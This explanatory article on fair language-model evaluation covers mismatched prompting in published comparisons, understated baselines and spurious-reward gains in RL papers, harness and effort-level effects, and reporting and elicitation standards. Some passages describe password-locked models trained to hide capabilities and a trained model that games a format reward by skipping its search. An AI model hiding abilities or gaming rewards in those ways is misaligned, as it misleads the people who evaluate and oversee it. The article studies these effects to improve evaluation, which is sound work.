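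A model's stated numerical confidence is a poor substitute for label probabilities when they are unavailable. With reasoning off, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit averaged 30.6% using label probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. Models tend to repeat the same few numbers, so many items are tied and it is hard to set a precise threshold.

Measuring recall at a strict false-positive limit also requires many safe items. With 300, a 1% limit allows only three false alarms, so a few unusual items can determine the threshold. The evaluator should set the threshold on tuning items, then report recall and the actual false-positive rate on the held-out set.

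## Comparing scores from models that were prompted differently

Reasoning before answering can raise a model's score by tens of points. If only one of two models reasons first, it can therefore outscore a model that is equally good or better. To correct for this, a reader needs scores for both models under the same method.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives the largest model, Gemini Ultra, a score of 90.04% on MMLU. The benchmark's creators put human experts at 89.8%, so Google described Ultra as the first model to reach expert level. The report's text compares Ultra's score with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%.

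The two scores came from different methods. OpenAI had measured GPT-4 with five solved questions in the prompt. For Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and used the majority answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used the model's greedy direct answer. Google called this method uncertainty-routed chain of thought, and chose the agreement threshold for each model on a validation set.

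Google also ran GPT-4 with routing, and an appendix compares the two models under two simpler methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Greedy direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought, no routing | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 chains of thought, with routing | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |

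MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is roughly 0.4 points. The second row is therefore a tie, and GPT-4 leads clearly in two of the other three. The claim about human experts also depends on the last row, because Ultra doesn't score above 85% with any other method.

The appendix scores explain why routing helped Ultra so much. Routing gives the same answer as the plain vote when the chains agree, and the direct answer when they disagree. Its 6-point gain over direct answers must therefore come from questions on which the chains agreed, where reasoning first helped Ultra. Its 5-point gain over plain voting must come from the rest, where reasoning first hurt. GPT-4 gained about 3 points from reasoning on the first group and lost almost nothing on the second, so switching to direct answers there made little difference.

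There are two ways to divide the 3.64-point gap between 90.04% and 86.4% into an effect of the method and an effect of the model:

(90.04 − 83.7) + (83.7 − 86.4) = 6.34 − 2.70

(90.04 − 87.29) + (87.29 − 86.4) = 2.75 + 0.89

In the first line, the method adds 6.34 points and Ultra is the weaker model by 2.70. In the second, the method adds only 0.89 points and Ultra is the stronger model by 2.75. Both lines are correct, because the method helped Ultra far more than it helped the other model. Which model was better at MMLU therefore depends on the method used.

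Google's main results table gave scores for both models under both methods, and a user willing to pay for 32 chains would have got the higher score from Ultra. But the text was misleading because it compared 90.04% with 86.4%, scores obtained with different methods.

The smaller Gemini Pro had an even larger lead that came mostly from the difference in prompting. The table lists 79.13% for Pro with eight chains of thought, next to 70% for GPT-3.5 with five examples. With five examples, Pro scored 71.8%. When *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) independently tested both models, Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

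### Weak baselines in training papers

The same error can affect comparisons of a single model before and after training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each problem, a reward function scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers then report the gain over the starting model.

That starting model is often a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *Position* (2025) describes a base model that continues a question with a wrong option, followed by a teacher's explanation of why it is wrong. An extractor that takes the first letter records a failure of reasoning, although the model was not trained to give the right answer first.

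Some of the reported gain can come from a higher parse rate. A model that learns no mathematics in training can still score sharply higher if it learns to put its answer where the extractor can parse it.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving reasoning. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), they did not find the improvements, because the papers had "significantly underreported" the starting models' scores compared with earlier published figures. The same source also cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim, which found understated baselines in 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than standard methods.

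A low baseline makes the size of a gain unreliable, but the training may still have taught the model something. One way to find out is to train a second copy with rewards unrelated to correctness. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains how this works in GRPO, a method that compares responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become +1, −1, +1 and −1. With true rewards, the correct responses get the positive values, but when a coin flip decides each reward, a wrong answer is as likely to get a positive value as a right one.

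*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. A paper that reported only the 29.1-point gain would attribute it to the true rewards, though most of it did not depend on them. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

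Researchers disagree about the cause. One group argues that clipping, a limit on how far each training update can move the model, amplifies Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Another argues that Qwen had memorised some of the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third group replies that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and reports gains in other model families when the starting model is strong enough.

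Memorisation may not explain every case. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved substantially when trained on incorrect rewards, although it showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites another study, which found that random rewards did not reliably help and attributed such gains to evaluation artifacts.

Some training schemes also reward format directly, so a response earns credit for having the required form even if the answer is wrong. This can raise the parse rate without making the answers more accurate. It can also discourage reasoning. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained models to search long videos for evidence, but a large format reward taught them to skip the search and answer immediately, even with a guess, because searching risked a formatting error that would lose the reward. The researchers dropped the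 format reward.

For a fair baseline, the starting model should get a prompt with a few solved examples that show the answer format, and the same answer extractor and token limit as the trained model. If its score is still well below the published one, the set-up is probably faulty. Training a copy of the starting model on format rewards alone then shows how much of the remaining gain comes from format. Because of the Qwen results, researchers should also test a second model family and a benchmark newer than the model.

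### Effort levels and harnesses in 2026

Recent announcements often compare models that reasoned for different lengths of time or ran in different harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model on a task, controls the input it receives and passes on its actions.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the highest score at any effort level. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover, it lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results separate the effects of model, effort and harness unusually well, although ARC-AGI-3 is not a classification benchmark.

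The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Astra's 99.9% came from a harness with both changes, as a footnote on the launch page discloses, while Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage missed it.

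ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and total cost in both harnesses at every effort level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
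| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard harness, Astra's best score was 55 points higher than Sol's, so Astra was a much better player. The launch page showed a 92-point gap, and the other 37 points came from the harness.

The effort labels are a poor guide to either quality or cost. In the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. In the other harness, it did better at high effort than at max. Max effort was the cheapest setting in both, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves. Similarly, Claude Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, Vending-Bench, at high effort rather than max, according to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

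By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Changing only the harness moved Astra's score by far more than the 2.3 points between the highest and lowest of these scores, so their order means little unless the models were run with the same harness. ARC Prize has said it will report results from both harnesses and label each one.

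Other test conditions reported on OpenAI's launch page also affect the comparison. On a test of recent software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, a 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. On the main FrontierCode score, Astra got 53.3% with an extra instruction about writing clean code and Claude Fable 5 got 53.5%, a gap that a change of prompt could easily reverse.

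Safeguards can also change which model a test measures. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full Fable 5 or a lesser model under the same name. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the lesser model took over 100% of the time. A score that mixes the two models' answers may be useful to users who get the same fallback, but it is a poor measure of what Fable 5 can do by itself.

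Unequal settings sometimes favour the competing models. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had the highest FrontierCode score among frontier models "even at medium effort". If the other models ran at their best settings, this is a stronger result than a win at equal effort. But each developer defines its own effort levels, and one model's medium may use more tokens than another's high. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 has no setting without reasoning, so it cannot be included in a comparison of direct-answer scores.

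### Four fair comparisons

Running every model with the same prompt and harness shows how they compare under one set of conditions. This takes little work, is easy to repeat, and prevents anyone from tuning the set-up to favour one model. ARC Prize adds that a truly general system should be able to work with a minimal interface that contains everything it needs.

Giving every model the same prompt can favor some models over others. In the science-question test by Biderman and colleagues, Mistral-7B led GPT-NeoX-20B by 46 points with lettered options and by 12 without them. The same instruction, such as "Write only the label", can also get a direct answer from one model and thousands of hidden reasoning tokens from another. In a classification benchmark, the evaluator should therefore compare models' direct answers separately from their reasoned answers, and leave the direct-answer column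 blank for any model that always reasons.

If each model is instead given its own best prompt and settings, the scores show what a competent user could get from it. OpenAI argues for tests that use the settings of its own products, since those are what customers have. Developers' advice also differs by model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes guidance on choosing an effort level for that model, and a prompt written for an older model may make it look less capable than it is.

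A developer may prompt its own model more carefully than the others, because it knows that model best and has a reason to try harder with it. Giving every model the same number of trial prompts and settings on the tuning items removes much of that advantage. Google's comparison partly met this standard, since it tuned the routing threshold separately for GPT-4. But Google designed the method, and Ultra gained about twice as much from it as GPT-4 did.

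A buyer may care more about which model gives the most correct labels for the money. An equal-cost comparison would not have allowed one model 32 chains of thought and the other a single answer. It also allows a cheap model to be run at a higher effort level, or to have its answer chosen by a vote among several. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows why cost figures are needed. It ranks that model first of 74 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index and lists it as the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 per task.

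Price is an unstable measure, however. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous versions, and a fast mode that can give the same answers sooner but costs twice as much per token. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

The most informative design is to run each model at several effort levels and plot accuracy against cost. GPT-5.4's rise from 77% to nearly 100% on the line-of-people task shows how much a single point on such a curve can leave out. Two curves can also cross, as in this invented example:

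| Cost per 1,000 items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 82% | 86% |
| $8 | 88% | 88% |
| $20 | 93% | 89% |

Model B is the better choice at $2, and Model A is better at $20. An announcement that compared A's best score with B's score at its lowest cost would show A leading by 7 points, although A trails by 4 points when both cost $2. According to claudefa.st, a fan site, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 with four charts of score against mean cost per task.

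The main objection to curves is their cost. ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs cost about $358,500 in total. A benchmark of short classification items is far cheaper to run, and three effort levels per model are often enough to show whether two models' curves cross. Each point has its own sampling error, so an apparent crossing needs a paired test at the budgets on either side of it. A company choosing a returns filter can ignore any point above its budget, but someone asking whether a model can do the task at all should look at the highest point on that model's curve.

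## What an evaluator should report

Readers can judge a gain from reasoning only if they know how the evaluator produced both scores, and most published results omit some of this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked for basic settings, including the prompt template, temperature, token limit and use of reasoning. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

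When a developer and an outside group both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them. The audit relies on structured records, so it may miss settings that a developer gives only in a PDF. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

### The list, item by item

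| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Full text of every prompt, including any system message | Crediting reasoning with a gain that came from a hint in one prompt |
| Worked examples, in the order used | Taking an effect of the examples for an effect of reasoning |
| Exact model version, provider and test dates | Taking a change in the model or its hosting for an effect of the prompt |
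| Reasoning effort and hidden reasoning tokens | Taking a short reply for a direct answer |
| Token limit, and how many responses reached it | Counting a cut-off response as a lack of ability |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Taking ordinary variation between runs for a gain |
| Answer extractor, and parse rate in each condition | Taking more readable answers for more accurate ones |
| Number of items, share of each label and chance level | Being impressed by 70% when one label covers 70% of the items |
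| Both scores and the paired difference, all with intervals | Treating a lucky sample as a real effect |
| Number of prompts and settings tried, and on which items | Taking the luckiest of ten prompts for the best one |
| Tokens and cost per item in each condition | Assuming that the gain was free |
| The responses themselves | Accepting a scoring error that nobody else can find |

A model's name doesn't fully identify what the evaluator tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can change its abilities. It recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. That check works only if the published score came from a similar prompt. If a model scores 52% when answering directly and the published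 score is 90%, the developer may have let the model reason before answering.

The number of runs matters even when the settings are known. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across these set-ups, but scores from a single set-up varied by about as much. A reader who saw one run of each prompt could easily mistake variation between runs for an effect of the wording.

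Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87 right, the overlapping intervals may mean there is no statistical reason to prefer the second model.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare two prompts run on the same items, because it ignores the pairing between results. Evaluators should also report how many items the model answered correctly with only the first prompt, and how many with only the second, so that readers can run McNemar's test.

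The International Network asks evaluators to record each change to the prompts they try, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could use this log to check whether both prompts got the same amount of tuning. Evaluators can also preregister a comparison by writing down the planned experiments before collecting any data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

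Releasing every response lets others rerun the extractor and read the failures, but it can spoil the benchmark, because later models may train on the published items. The Canadian guidance favours withholding a large part of the test set and sharing sensitive material only with trusted bodies. An evaluator who withholds the items can still publish an item number, the extracted label and a right-or-wrong mark for every response, so that readers can recompute all the accuracy figures. Publishing the full text of a sample of responses also lets readers check the extractor.

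### A filled-in example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on the invented returns benchmark. The set-up fits in a short block:

```
Items       500 held-out items: 250 VALID, 250 INVALID (chance: 50%)
Model       Model M, version of 1 October 2026, developer's own API
Reasoning   Effort "none"; no hidden reasoning tokens in any response
Limit       1,024 output tokens; no response reached it
Sampling    Temperature 0, one run per condition
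Examples    None
Extractor   Label on the last line that starts with "Label:"
Scoring     A response with no valid label counts as wrong
Prompts     Five direct and five justified, tried on 100 tuning items
Prices      $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens
Released    All prompts and all 2,500 responses
```

The results table then gives every condition the same columns:

| Condition | Valid labels | Accuracy (95% interval) | Difference from direct, in points (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 items |
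|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 498 | 52.4% (48.0 to 56.7) | | $0.22 |
| Direct answer, reworded | 497 | 53.6% (49.2 to 57.9) | +1.2 (−2.8 to +5.2) | $0.22 |
| Label first, then reasons | 500 | 51.8% (47.4 to 56.1) | −0.6 (−4.5 to +3.3) | $0.62 |
| 80 filler tokens, then label | 495 | 56.2% (51.8 to 60.5) | +3.8 (−0.4 to +8.0) | $0.30 |
| Justified answer | 496 | 90.2% (87.3 to 92.5) | +37.8 (+32.8 to +42.8) | $0.63 |

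Only the justified prompt was right on 210 items, and only the direct prompt was right on 21. A careful conclusion would be:

> On 500 held-out items from this benchmark, model M's accuracy rose from 52.4% with direct answers to 90.2% when it wrote a justification first, a paired gain of 37.8 points (95% interval 32.8 to 42.8). None of the three controls raised accuracy by more than 4 points.

The direct prompt produced only two unreadable answers, worth at most 0.4 points, so they cannot explain the gain. The filler result is inconclusive because its interval includes both no effect and a gain of 8 points. The sentence covers only "this benchmark" because the model may have used clues in how the items were written, and the table has no condition that tests for this.

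A misleading conclusion from the same data would be:

> Model M already knows whether a return is valid 90% of the time, and asking it to think unlocks that knowledge.

The 90% figure is correct, but the table doesn't show that the model had the label before it wrote the justification. The controls are evidence against this, since rewording the prompt and adding filler recovered little of the gain. The sentence also omits the 52.4% that a customer would get from a label-only filter.

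The opposite claim, that model M cannot apply the returns rule without writing out its reasoning, is also too strong, because the evaluator tried only a few direct prompts, with no worked examples or fine-tuning.

### Which score to lead with

An evaluator should headline the score that answers the evaluation's question, measured on held-out items. If the question is how much reasoning helps, the headline should be the paired difference, with both scores beside it. A 38-point gain from 52% to 90% can turn an unusable classifier into a useful one, while the same gain from 10% to 48% on a two-label task would suggest a problem with the format.

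To report how a product behaves, the evaluator should lead with the score obtained using the product's own prompt, reasoning effort, token limit and provider. For a shop that runs model M as a label-only filter, that score is 52.4%. If the shop lets the model write a justification first, the score is 90.2%, at almost three times the cost. The evaluator should also leave the product's safeguards on, because refusals are part of what customers experience.

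To learn whether a model could do something dangerous, an evaluator needs the score from strong elicitation. If the two labels indicated whether a laboratory procedure for making a toxin would work, a reported score of 52.4% would suggest that the model is no help, although anyone could get 90.2% by adding one sentence to the prompt. Refusals can also hide an ability, so the evaluator should report which safeguards were active.

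METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, proposes a practical test under which elicitation is too weak if another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The direct prompt in the example fails this test.

METR also recommends a compute budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. Its protocol is for long tasks that a model does on its own, but the same calculation can be made for short ones. If a clerk paid $20 an hour needs 30 seconds per return, the labour costs about 17 cents and the budget is about 33 cents. A justified answer costs 0.063 cents, so the evaluator could spend more than 500 times as much on higher effort or repeated attempts.

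The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers such evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These two conditions can require different scores. For instance, if outsiders can download and fine-tune a model, a score from prompting alone may describe ordinary use well but understate what a skilled misuser could achieve.

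### Wording a low score

A score near chance shows that the methods tried did not produce better answers. A report that lists those methods can accurately describe the ability as "not elicited by these methods". Saying that the model "cannot" do the task would also make a claim about methods that nobody tried.

Hofstätter and colleagues trained language models to display certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit those capabilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. An evaluator who had tried only a few prompts might have concluded that the models lacked abilities the researchers knew they had. Abilities may be easier to elicit from ordinary models, which haven't been trained to require a password.

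The first step towards a stronger claim is to rule out failures of the test itself. METR recommends having someone read every run that scored below the maximum to work out why, and checking that success rates approach 100% as tasks get easier. If a model fails on the returns benchmark even when the item includes "returned 3 days after delivery", the cause is probably the prompt or the format.

The next step is to raise the token budget. The AI Security Institute notes that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a model solves 10% of tasks and gains 5 points per doubling, eight times the budget brings it to 25%. A success rate that is still rising is therefore evidence against the claim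 that the model "cannot" do the tasks, while a rate that stays flat over several doublings is evidence for it. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the institute's runs cost about $10 each on average, so short classification items should rarely be too expensive to test this way.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence than the other methods discussed here. If a model still scores near chance on new items after training on many labelled examples, it is much less likely to have a hidden ability. Success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the task. The evaluator can also apply the same elicitation methods to a model that is known to have the ability, such as a password-locked one. If the methods fail on that model, their failure on the tested model is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

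The statistics must also support the claim. METR advises that anyone who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should keep testing until the whole 95% interval lies below it, correcting for early stopping, or else treat the model as above it. If the threshold were 60%, model M's direct score would meet this standard because its interval ends at 56.7%, but a score of 52 out of 100 would not, because its interval runs from 42% to 62%. METR suggests rerunning the tasks to narrow the interval, but a small benchmark may need more items instead.

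Evaluators should decide what would count as a negative result before they see the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify their conclusions, and whether they preregistered these conditions.

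After all these steps, an evaluator might write, "No method we tried, including fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled items, raised direct-answer accuracy above 57%." To say without qualification that the model cannot do better, the evaluator needs an argument that also covers untried methods, for example that the prompt and the training data lack information the label depends on, such as a parcel's delivery date.

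### What published guidance says about reasoning

Published guidance generally recommends describing the elicitation, but often doesn't mention reasoning settings explicitly. The International Network gives the clearest instruction, which is to report reasoning effort alongside the results and set it according to the purpose of the evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (23 July 2026) describes this guidance as the network's first best-practice document.

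| Guidance | What it says about reasoning |
|---|---|
| International Network | Report the reasoning effort with the results |
| Reuel and colleagues | Reasoning is one of the settings checked for reproducibility |
| EU code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | Adjusting the computation used while answering is one example of elicitation |
| AI Security Institute, elicitation protocol | Exhaust prompting techniques that could help, including chain of thought |
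| METR | Sets a compute budget for each task |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Describe the elicitation in sufficient detail, with no separate item for reasoning |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Report any setting that could affect results, with temperature and prompts as examples |

Some of these differences are due to publication dates. METR published its protocol in March 2024, before models came with a reasoning-effort setting. Fixing a compute budget does not remove the need to report the effort setting, because a model may use only a small part of the budget at low effort.

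The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance and says that one of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The International Network builds on the draft and refers readers to it for more detail on settings such as sampling and reasoning effort. The draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls elicitation.

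The documents also differ on how far to standardise a test. The EU code and METR's protocol focus on finding what a model could do, which favours tuning the set-up for each model. The International Network says that scoring should always be the same across models, but that whether prompts and settings must also be identical depends on the goal. The AI Security Institute says its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

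The EU code is the most closely linked to the law, although signing it is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement scheduled to begin a year later. The International Network notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which is hard without stating the reasoning settings.

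The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues has an item for results under alternative testing conditions, which would cover a direct-answer score, but none for the parse rate. An evaluator who uses the checklist to report on direct and justified answers should add the parse rate for each condition.
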